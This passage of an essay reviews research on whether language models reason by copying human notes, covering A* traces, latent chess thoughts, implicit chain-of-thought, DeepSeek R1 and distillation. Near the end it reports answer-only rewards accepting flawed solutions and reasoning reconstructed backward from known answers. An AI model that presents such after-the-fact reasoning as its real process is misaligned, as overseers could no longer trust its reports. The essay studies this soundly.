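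The searches came from A*, a standard method for finding a shortest path. A* keeps a list of squares to explore and records two numbers for each: g, the number of steps taken to reach it, and h, an estimate of the number still to come. It explores the square with the lowest total first. From square (2, 10) to square (8, 3), for example, h could be 6 + 7 = 13, the number of steps if there were no walls. Each line of the trace names a square and gives its g and h, so a program can check whether A* would have written that line.

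The position paper *Stop Anthropomorphizing Intermediate Tokens as Reasoning/Thinking Traces!* (2025) summarises experiments in which its authors trained further models on swapped traces. Each training example contained one maze, a search through a different maze, and then the right path through the first. With some of these nonsensical formats, the models did as well as those trained on real searches, or better. Further training made their paths more accurate, but very few of their traces became valid. The paper suggests that a consistent pattern in the training text may help more than the text's meaning.

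If so, a trace that improves a model's answers may still be useless as an account of how the model found them. But these models learned one narrow task, and the correct paths remained in their training data. A path is also a long answer, and the model gets a new pass for each square it writes, so it may be able to do much of the computation while writing the path. The swapped traces also don't show that a model trained on valid searches ignores those searches. To find out, researchers would have to alter the searches while the model is solving a maze.

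### Silent thoughts in chess

A few models do part of their reasoning without words, by feeding the top layer's vector back in as the next input. Nobody can read these latent thoughts as text, but researchers can still replace them. Kshirsagar (2026), in *The Weight of Silence*, replaced them in a chess model built on Qwen3-14B.

The model first learned to explain moves in five written sections. Kshirsagar then replaced the first two sections with four latent thoughts and applied reinforcement learning that rewarded good legal moves. The table shows how often the model's move was legal on the same 100 positions before and after reinforcement learning.

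| What fills the four positions | Before reinforcement learning | After |
|---|---|---|
| The model's own thoughts | 48% | 58% |
| One average vector, the same for every board | 48% | 58% |
| Random vectors of the usual size | 48% | 60% |
| Nothing, with the positions removed | 44% | 57% |
| Padding | 39% | 53% |
| Zeros | 1% | 9% |

The content of the latent thoughts made no measurable difference to performance. Removing the thoughts reduced performance slightly, an effect that became statistically clear for the later model when Kshirsagar tested 1,000 positions. Performance collapsed only when the thoughts were replaced with zeros, an input the model had never received before. He concludes that training with latent thoughts improved the model's weights, and that the model doesn't use the thoughts as a scratchpad while it plays.

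However, the thoughts contained hardly any information for the model to use. The vectors for different boards scored 0.99 for similarity, where 1 means they point in exactly the same direction. The model had learned four nearly fixed vectors, so the experiment doesn't show that it ignored an accurate analysis of the position. It also played poorly, choosing the best move in 9% or 10% of positions, about as often as random legal play would. Each version comes from a single training run.

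The developers of Switch, a mathematics model, drew the opposite conclusion from a similar pattern. According to Kshirsagar, they tested problems that Switch had solved with latent thoughts and found that replacing those thoughts with zeros reduced accuracy from 100% to 33%. Random vectors reduced it by 9.5 points, and skipping the thoughts reduced it by 19. They took this as evidence that the thoughts help the model solve problems. Their interpretation is more plausible for Switch than for chess because random vectors and skipping caused larger losses, but the effect of zeros is weak evidence in both cases because any unfamiliar input might disrupt a model.

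The chess model also still wrote the last three sections of its explanation before each move, and Kshirsagar's replacements didn't change them. Those sections may have mattered more than the silent part, though some clearly didn't describe the actual position. Before reinforcement learning, the model often claimed a checkmate that didn't exist and justified it in almost the same words for unrelated positions.

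## Whether copying the notes copies the reasoning

Kshirsagar's chess model had learned to write explanations that often didn't fit the position. Yet there is a simple argument that a model can learn to reason by imitating written reasoning:

1. Human notes record the steps of the reasoning.
2. Each step follows from what is already on the page.
3. A model can learn each step.
4. Therefore, a model that imitates the notes reproduces the reasoning.

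This is close to Turing's argument about notes, except that the model has to learn the rules from examples.

The argument works for the sums that Nye and colleagues used, where each line follows from the one before. A model that learns to write the next line can do the whole sum by repeating that step. The network may add the digits in a way nothing like a person's mental arithmetic, but that hardly matters because the whole addition procedure is written on the page.

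Most human notes have larger gaps, like the one between the crossed-out 272 and the 282.

### Hidden information and hidden computation

Let h stand for whatever is in the writer's mind but not on the page. The probability of the next note is then

p(next | notes) = Σₕ p(h | notes) · p(next | notes, h)

For each possible mental state h, we multiply the probability that the writer is in that state by the probability that someone in that state would write the next note. We then add up the results.

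Suppose the page ends with "47 × 6 = 272", and people who make this slip notice it 30% of the time. The best prediction from the page alone is then a 30% chance that the writer's next mark is a line through 272. More calculation can't improve this prediction, because the page looks the same whether or not the writer has noticed the slip.

The 282 that she writes afterwards is different because the input determines it. The computation is hidden, since she does it in her head, but 47 × 6 has only one correct value, so a predictor that can multiply doesn't need to know her thoughts.

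An ideal predictor with unlimited computing power would recover all of the hidden computation, but it could only assign the right probabilities to hidden information. Some hidden information, such as which method the person used to get 282, makes no difference to the prediction.

A transformer can do only a limited amount of computation per token. If a calculation the writer didn't write down takes more than that, the model has to spread its probability over the possible results, just as it would if it were missing information. Extra tokens can give the model the steps it needs to do the calculation, but to get missing information it has to ask someone or look it up.

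### Building on a guess

Suppose an author needs to know whether 8051 is prime. She notices that it is 49 less than 8100, so it equals 90² − 7², which is 83 × 97. She writes only "8051 is not prime" and bases the next paragraph on that.

Suppose that a model can't factor 8051 in one pass, and that half of the numbers authors discuss in this way are prime. The model's best prediction is 50% for "prime" and 50% for "composite". When it generates its own text, it picks one, is right half the time, and continues from that choice. If an argument depends on five independent questions like this one, the model gets all five right with probability (1/2)⁵, or about 3%. Even if it answered each question correctly 90% of the time, it would get all five right only 59% of the time.

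The model could avoid guessing by writing out 90² − 7² before giving its verdict. But the writers it imitates gave their verdicts without writing out that step, so it learns from their texts to skip it too.

Training also penalizes guessing only weakly. A guess with a 50% chance of being right adds one bit of prediction error. Five such guesses in a 500-token text raise the average error by 0.01 bits per token, but they leave the argument with about a 3% chance of being sound.

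People normally check a number before they call it prime, so in human text the sentence "8051 is prime" is good evidence that 8051 is prime. A model trained on such text will treat the sentence as evidence even if the model itself has just written it as a guess.

In *Shaking the foundations*, Ortega, Kunesch and colleagues (2021) analysed this problem with a game. One of two boxes contains a prize and the other contains a frog. An expert knows which box has the prize and always opens it, so in the records of the game, the opened box always contains the prize.

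A model trained on these records predicts the expert well. It gives each box a 50% chance of being the one the expert opens, and once the expert has opened a box, it correctly predicts a prize. If the model plays the game itself without information about where the prize is, it picks a box at random and still predicts a prize with certainty, although the real chance is 50%.

If θ is the location of the prize and a is the choice of box, the model should update its probabilities differently in the two cases:

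- After the expert's choice: P(θ | a) ∝ P(θ) · P(a | θ)
- After its own choice: P(θ | do(a)) = P(θ)

The notation do(a) means the choice a came from outside the process that normally produces it. The expert's choice is evidence about θ because it depended on θ. The model's own choice did not depend on θ, so it should leave the odds unchanged.

In a longer example, Ortega and colleagues used a slot machine with five levers. The best lever pays out 75% of the time and the others 25%. An expert who knows the best lever pulls it 60% of the time and each of the others 10% of the time. Seeing the expert pull a lever therefore multiplies the odds that it is the best one, compared with any particular other lever, by six. A pull without a payout divides those odds by three.

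If a model treats its own pulls as the expert's, each pull therefore doubles its odds on that lever, even when the pull pays nothing. In two of three runs with this mistake, the model settled on a wrong lever. In one of them, it pulled the same bad lever 19 times out of 20 and got five payouts. In three runs without the mistake, it ended up mostly pulling the best lever. These runs are too few to do more than illustrate the effect, which the doubling explains.

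Ortega and colleagues apply the analysis to language models, with θ standing for an author's intentions, mood or anything else the model can't observe. They warn that a model will reach false conclusions if it treats the tokens it generates like tokens from a person. In their case, the expert has information that is hidden from the model. A calculation that the expert doesn't write down has the same effect if the model can't do it in one pass, because the model is then just as uncertain about the verdict.

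The problem disappears if the input already reveals what the expert knew, and Ortega and colleagues expect it to be small in many practical settings. Where it occurs, a larger model or more recordings won't remove it. Their solution is to have the expert demonstrate what to do after each choice the model makes. A recording can't supply this because it shows only what followed the expert's own choices. How to learn the right behaviour from recordings alone was still an open problem when they wrote.

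Human notes are recordings of this kind. The page for 47 × 86 shows how one person continued after she wrote 272, but not what she would have done after a mistake that only a model would make.

### Predicting a text can be harder than writing it

Yudkowsky (2023), a co-founder of MIRI, argued in *GPTs are Predictors, not Imitators* that predicting text can demand more ability than writing it. One of his examples is a list in which each line gives the product of two primes, followed by the primes. An author can write the line "8051, 83, 97" by choosing two primes and multiplying them, but a model predicting the line from left to right has to factor 8051 before it can predict 83.

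Another example is text that took people hours or days to write, where the model must predict each word with a fixed number of layers. In both cases, the training objective keeps rewarding improvement after the model has reached human ability.

This is a good reply to the claim that human text sets a ceiling on what a predictor can learn. But training doesn't always produce an ability that the objective rewards, and Yudkowsky says that GPT obviously won't manage to predict large prime factors. A commenter defending him below the post accepts that the lowest possible error is a poor guide to the error a particular system will reach.

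Yudkowsky doesn't think a model would reason like the people whose writing it predicts, even if it became an excellent predictor. Predicting people is a different task from being a person, so he would be surprised if models did it by thinking as people do. He compares a model to an actress who knows someone well enough to guess which mistakes he would make and play them, without being prone to them herself.

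Another reply treats texts as logs of the processes that produced them. A model trained to predict millions of such logs might do best by learning the processes, as someone who reads enough chess games could work out the rules. This is plausible for processes that leave clear traces, as long multiplication does in worked sums. A model that learned long multiplication could predict sums that weren't in its training data.

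But as with the invented thoughts, different processes can produce the same text, so the model could learn one that no person uses. Astral Codex Ten's *Next-Token Predictor Is An AI's Job, Not Its Species* argues that next-token prediction describes these systems at the level of how people train them, not at the level of how they work once trained. The training objective therefore doesn't rule out reasoning inside the model or indicate what kind to expect.

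### Learning to leave out steps

People write down fewer steps as they gain practice. *Implicit Chain of Thought Reasoning via Knowledge Distillation* (2023) used this as an analogy when it proposed training models on written steps and then having them answer without writing any.

In *From Explicit CoT to Implicit CoT*, Deng, Choi and Shieber (2024) found a simpler way to do this. They first trained GPT-2 Small, a model with 117 million parameters, to multiply with all the steps written out. For 12 × 34, the steps are 48 + 360. They then kept training the model while removing tokens from the beginning of the steps, a few at a time, until only the question and the answer remained.

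The table shows the percentage of correct answers for numbers of different lengths.

| Training | 4 digits × 4 digits | 5 × 5 | 7 × 7 | 9 × 9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Steps written out, including in the test | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Steps gradually removed | 100 | 95 | 95 | 99 |
| Answers only, from the start | 29 | 1 | 0 | 0 |

A written solution for two nine-digit numbers takes 246 tokens of intermediate steps. The model learned to answer without any of them, about 11 times as fast. With 11-digit numbers it still needed some of the steps, but it got over 70% right with the others removed.

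The gains were smaller on school word problems. Mistral 7B got 68% right with written steps, 51% after Deng and colleagues gradually removed the steps during training, and 38% when they trained it only on answers. These problems vary more than multiplication, so the model has no single procedure to learn.

Bai, Pres and colleagues (2025), in *Why Can't Transformers Learn Multiplication?*, looked inside a two-layer transformer trained in this way, from scratch, on four-digit numbers. With gradual removal, it got every test answer right. When trained only on answers, the same network and a 12-layer one each got about 1% right.

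To see what the successful model had learned, it helps to do 47 × 86 by columns:

- Ones: 7 × 6 = 42. Write 2 and carry 4.
- Tens: 4 × 6 + 7 × 8 + 4 = 84. Write 4 and carry 8.
- Hundreds: 4 × 8 + 8 = 40. Write 0 and carry 4.
- Thousands: write 4.

The digits give 4042 when read from the bottom up. Each column total (42, 84 and 40) determines the next digit and the next carry. Bai and colleagues could estimate such totals much more accurately from the successful model's internal vectors than from the failed model's.

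The first layer of the successful model attends to pairs of digits and stores information about their products at earlier positions in the text. The second layer collects the products needed for the current digit of the answer.

The training text worked out multiplication in rows, such as 282 and 3760 for 47 × 86, with their running sum, but the model apparently ended up using column totals. It also represents the ten digits as the corners of a prism, with the even digits around one pentagon and the odd digits around the other. Bai and colleagues call their analysis partial, so the model may do other things too, but it is hard to see this as a copy of what a person does when she skips a step she has practised.

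The network trained only on answers learned the first and last few digits but never the middle ones, which depend on the most products. Bai and colleagues then trained an identical network to also predict the column total at every digit, and it reached 99% accuracy without any written steps. The architecture was therefore capable of the calculation, but ordinary training had not produced a network that could do it.

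Larger models and more training data may help somewhat. Deng and colleagues cite a two-billion-parameter model that learned from answers alone to multiply four-digit numbers with 95% accuracy. *On the Mirage of Long-Range Dependency, with an Application to Integer Multiplication* (2026) instead attributes the difficulty to writing the problem as a single line of tokens. If the digit products are laid out on a two-dimensional grid, multiplication becomes a series of local steps, and a network with 321 parameters is enough. Turing could replace the page with a tape because the layout doesn't affect what a machine can compute, but it can affect what a network learns.

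These experiments support the claim that a model can learn each step, since they show that one pass can do a lot of unwritten work. But the models first received either the steps or a signal that stood in for them. For a calculation that people do in their heads and never write down, ordinary text is closer to the bottom row of the table.

### What a network can represent and what it can learn

Abbe, Bengio and colleagues (2024), in *How Far Can Transformers Reason?*, tried to explain more generally why training misses solutions that exist. They define the globality of a task as the number of parts of the input a network must look at together to learn anything useful about the answer beyond what it could learn from token counts.

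Their main example is a list of links that form either one large loop or two loops of half the size. The model has to determine whether two marked points are connected. If each of the smaller loops has n links, any n − 1 links look the same in both cases, so considering fewer than n links at once gives the model no hint. A network with about 10 million parameters failed to learn the task for loops of seven or more links within 100,000 training steps, and larger networks also needed steeply more training as the loops grew.

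Abbe and colleagues proved that, for a variant of this task, even large transformers trained from random weights with standard methods can't learn to do noticeably better than guessing as the loops grow. They conjecture that the same holds for every task whose globality grows with input length. The proof relies on technical assumptions and doesn't cover networks already trained on other text.

Whether a scratchpad helps depends on what the training text puts in it. The negative result still holds if the model has space for extra tokens but no guidance on what to write. But when the training examples show how to follow the links one at a time, each new token depends on only about three earlier ones, and the model learns the task easily. The same is true for parity, because each running result depends only on the previous one and the next bit.

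This supports the imitation argument where the notes are detailed enough, but it also shows that notes can fail to teach the general method. Abbe and colleagues trained a model to follow links on paths of six steps and tested it on paths of 12. It was perfect on paths like those it had seen and failed on the longer ones. The individual steps were no harder, but the model had also learned how long a solution should be.

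They fixed this by letting the model see only the question and its latest state when it wrote the next one, so it couldn't rely on how many steps it had already taken. The model then handled the longer paths. With a similar method, models trained on sums of up to 10 digits could add 18-digit numbers. Together, the question and the latest state form a complete note in Turing's sense.

So the argument from imitation holds only if the model both writes the right steps and learns the rule that connects them, rather than some other regularity, such as the usual number of steps. In the small experiments above, the researchers could force this because they knew the rule and wrote the notes themselves, but nobody can do that for everything people write.

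### Rewarding answers instead of copying notes

The alternative is to let a model write whatever helps it get the right answer. The best-known example is R1, which the Chinese company DeepSeek described in Nature in 2025. According to Scientific American's *Secrets of DeepSeek AI Model Revealed in Landmark Paper*, DeepSeek rewarded the model for correct answers instead of teaching it to follow human-selected reasoning examples. The model tried different approaches to mathematics and programming problems and received a score of 1 for a correct answer and 0 otherwise, according to Science News' *A look under the hood of DeepSeek’s AI models doesn’t provide all the answers*.

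On the five questions about primes, a model that guesses every answer earns a reward about once in 32 attempts. If it sometimes writes out the factors first, those attempts succeed more often, so training makes the model more likely to do this. The steps only have to be small enough for the model to do one after the other, and they don't need to resemble anything a mathematician would write down.

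The reward also depends on how the model continues from its own tokens, which recordings of experts can't show. If the model guesses that 8051 is prime and reaches a wrong answer as a result, it gets no reward, so it can learn to check its guesses or stop making them.

DeepSeek first applied this training to a language model that hadn't been fine-tuned on worked solutions, producing R1-Zero. Nature Asia reports that R1-Zero scored 77.9% on a mathematics benchmark, compared with 79.8% for R1, which had additional training. Most of the ability therefore didn't depend on copying selected human solutions.

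R1-Zero still relied on imitation. It started from DeepSeek-V3, which had learned to predict an enormous amount of text, much of it by people explaining something. This probably matters for Abbe and colleagues' result about unguided scratchpads, which concerns networks that start from random weights. A model gets no reward until it produces a right answer, and the earlier imitation helps it produce the first ones.

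The company's paper, *DeepSeek-R1*, reports that R1-Zero's reasoning was hard to read and mixed languages. To fix this, the developers trained R1 on some examples before its reward training. Nature Asia notes that R1 still sometimes mixes languages. A reward for correct answers does not train a model to keep its notes readable for people. A word from another language or an abbreviation that only the model can use may work just as well.

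Steps written by a model can also be better training data than steps written by a person. In *Shape of Thought*, Chandra, Agrawal and colleagues (2025) trained small models on solutions by people and on solutions by a larger model, Gemma-2-27B. They separated the larger model's solutions by whether the final answer was right. The table gives each small model's best accuracy, in per cent.

| Model and test | Human solutions | Model solutions with right answers | Model solutions with wrong answers |
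|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-2B, school word problems | 29 | 38 | 40 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, school word problems | 39 | 58 | 59 |
| Gemma-2-2B, competition problems | 17 | 23 | 19 |
| Gemma-2-9B, competition problems | 30 | 34 | 32 |
| Gemma-2-2B, Countdown | – | 36 | 16 |

Solutions with wrong answers taught more than correct ones written by people, partly because many of the wrong-answer solutions were mostly right. Chandra and colleagues read ten of Gemma's and found only minor problems in six. When they had Gemma write solutions that were wrong throughout, with invented formulas, accuracy on the competition problems fell to 8%. Right answers also made a large difference on Countdown, where every operation has to be exact.

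They think the other part is that a model learns more easily from text that resembles its own. At the start of training, Gemma-2-2B predicted the human solutions much less well than any of the model-written ones. Gemma-2-27B then paraphrased the human solutions, with instructions not to add details. Training on the paraphrases raised Gemma-2-2B's score from 17% to 20%, about halfway to its score with correct model solutions. Gemma-2-9B scored 37% with the paraphrases, higher than with anything in the table.

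The paraphrases were only slightly easier to predict than the originals, so resemblance may not explain the whole gain. The figures are the highest test scores from each training run, so they are all somewhat inflated. The largest model had nine billion parameters, and the pattern may not hold for much larger ones. Still, the results cast some doubt on the idea that the best way to learn reasoning is to copy people who do it correctly.

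*Revisiting Complete Reasoning Traces for Post-Training* (2026) describes how developers now train smaller models on selected reasoning by larger ones, with competitive results. The smaller model copies notes that another transformer wrote and was able to use, so the steps are more likely to be the right size for it than the steps in human notes.

### Capable without being a copy

Rewarding a model only for correct answers does not determine how it reaches them. In one example from Chandra and colleagues, the task is to count the ways a student can choose four of six courses, including English and at least one of two mathematics courses. Gemma split the problem into overlapping cases and counted some programmes twice, but still arrived at the correct total of 9. Software that checks only the answer would reward this solution. The researchers read ten of Gemma's solutions with correct answers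 and found that four were fundamentally flawed.

Reasoning can also look right without having led to the answer. *TraceForge* (2026) trained a model to take a question and its answer and write reasoning that ends at that answer. Another language model then estimated how likely each text was to be genuine reasoning from the model family being imitated. The estimates averaged 0.54 for the reconstructed reasoning and 0.66 for the real reasoning. The difference is fairly small, even though the generator had the answer from the start. The scores measure how authentic the text seems, not whether its steps are correct.

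High scores on difficult problems are therefore good evidence that a model can solve them, but much weaker evidence about whether it solves them as people do, because very different methods can lead to the same answer. For example, Bai and colleagues' network and the person with the pencil would both get 4042.

Comparing the model's mistakes with the person's would be better evidence. A model that had learned her way of multiplying should sometimes make the same carrying error she did, make it more often on problems where people do, and catch it by comparing the result with a round number. Training by imitation encourages a model to predict such errors, though, like Yudkowsky's actress, it can predict them without being prone to them itself. Rewarding correct answers discourages the errors, because it makes every chain of steps that ends in the wrong answer, 4032, less likely.
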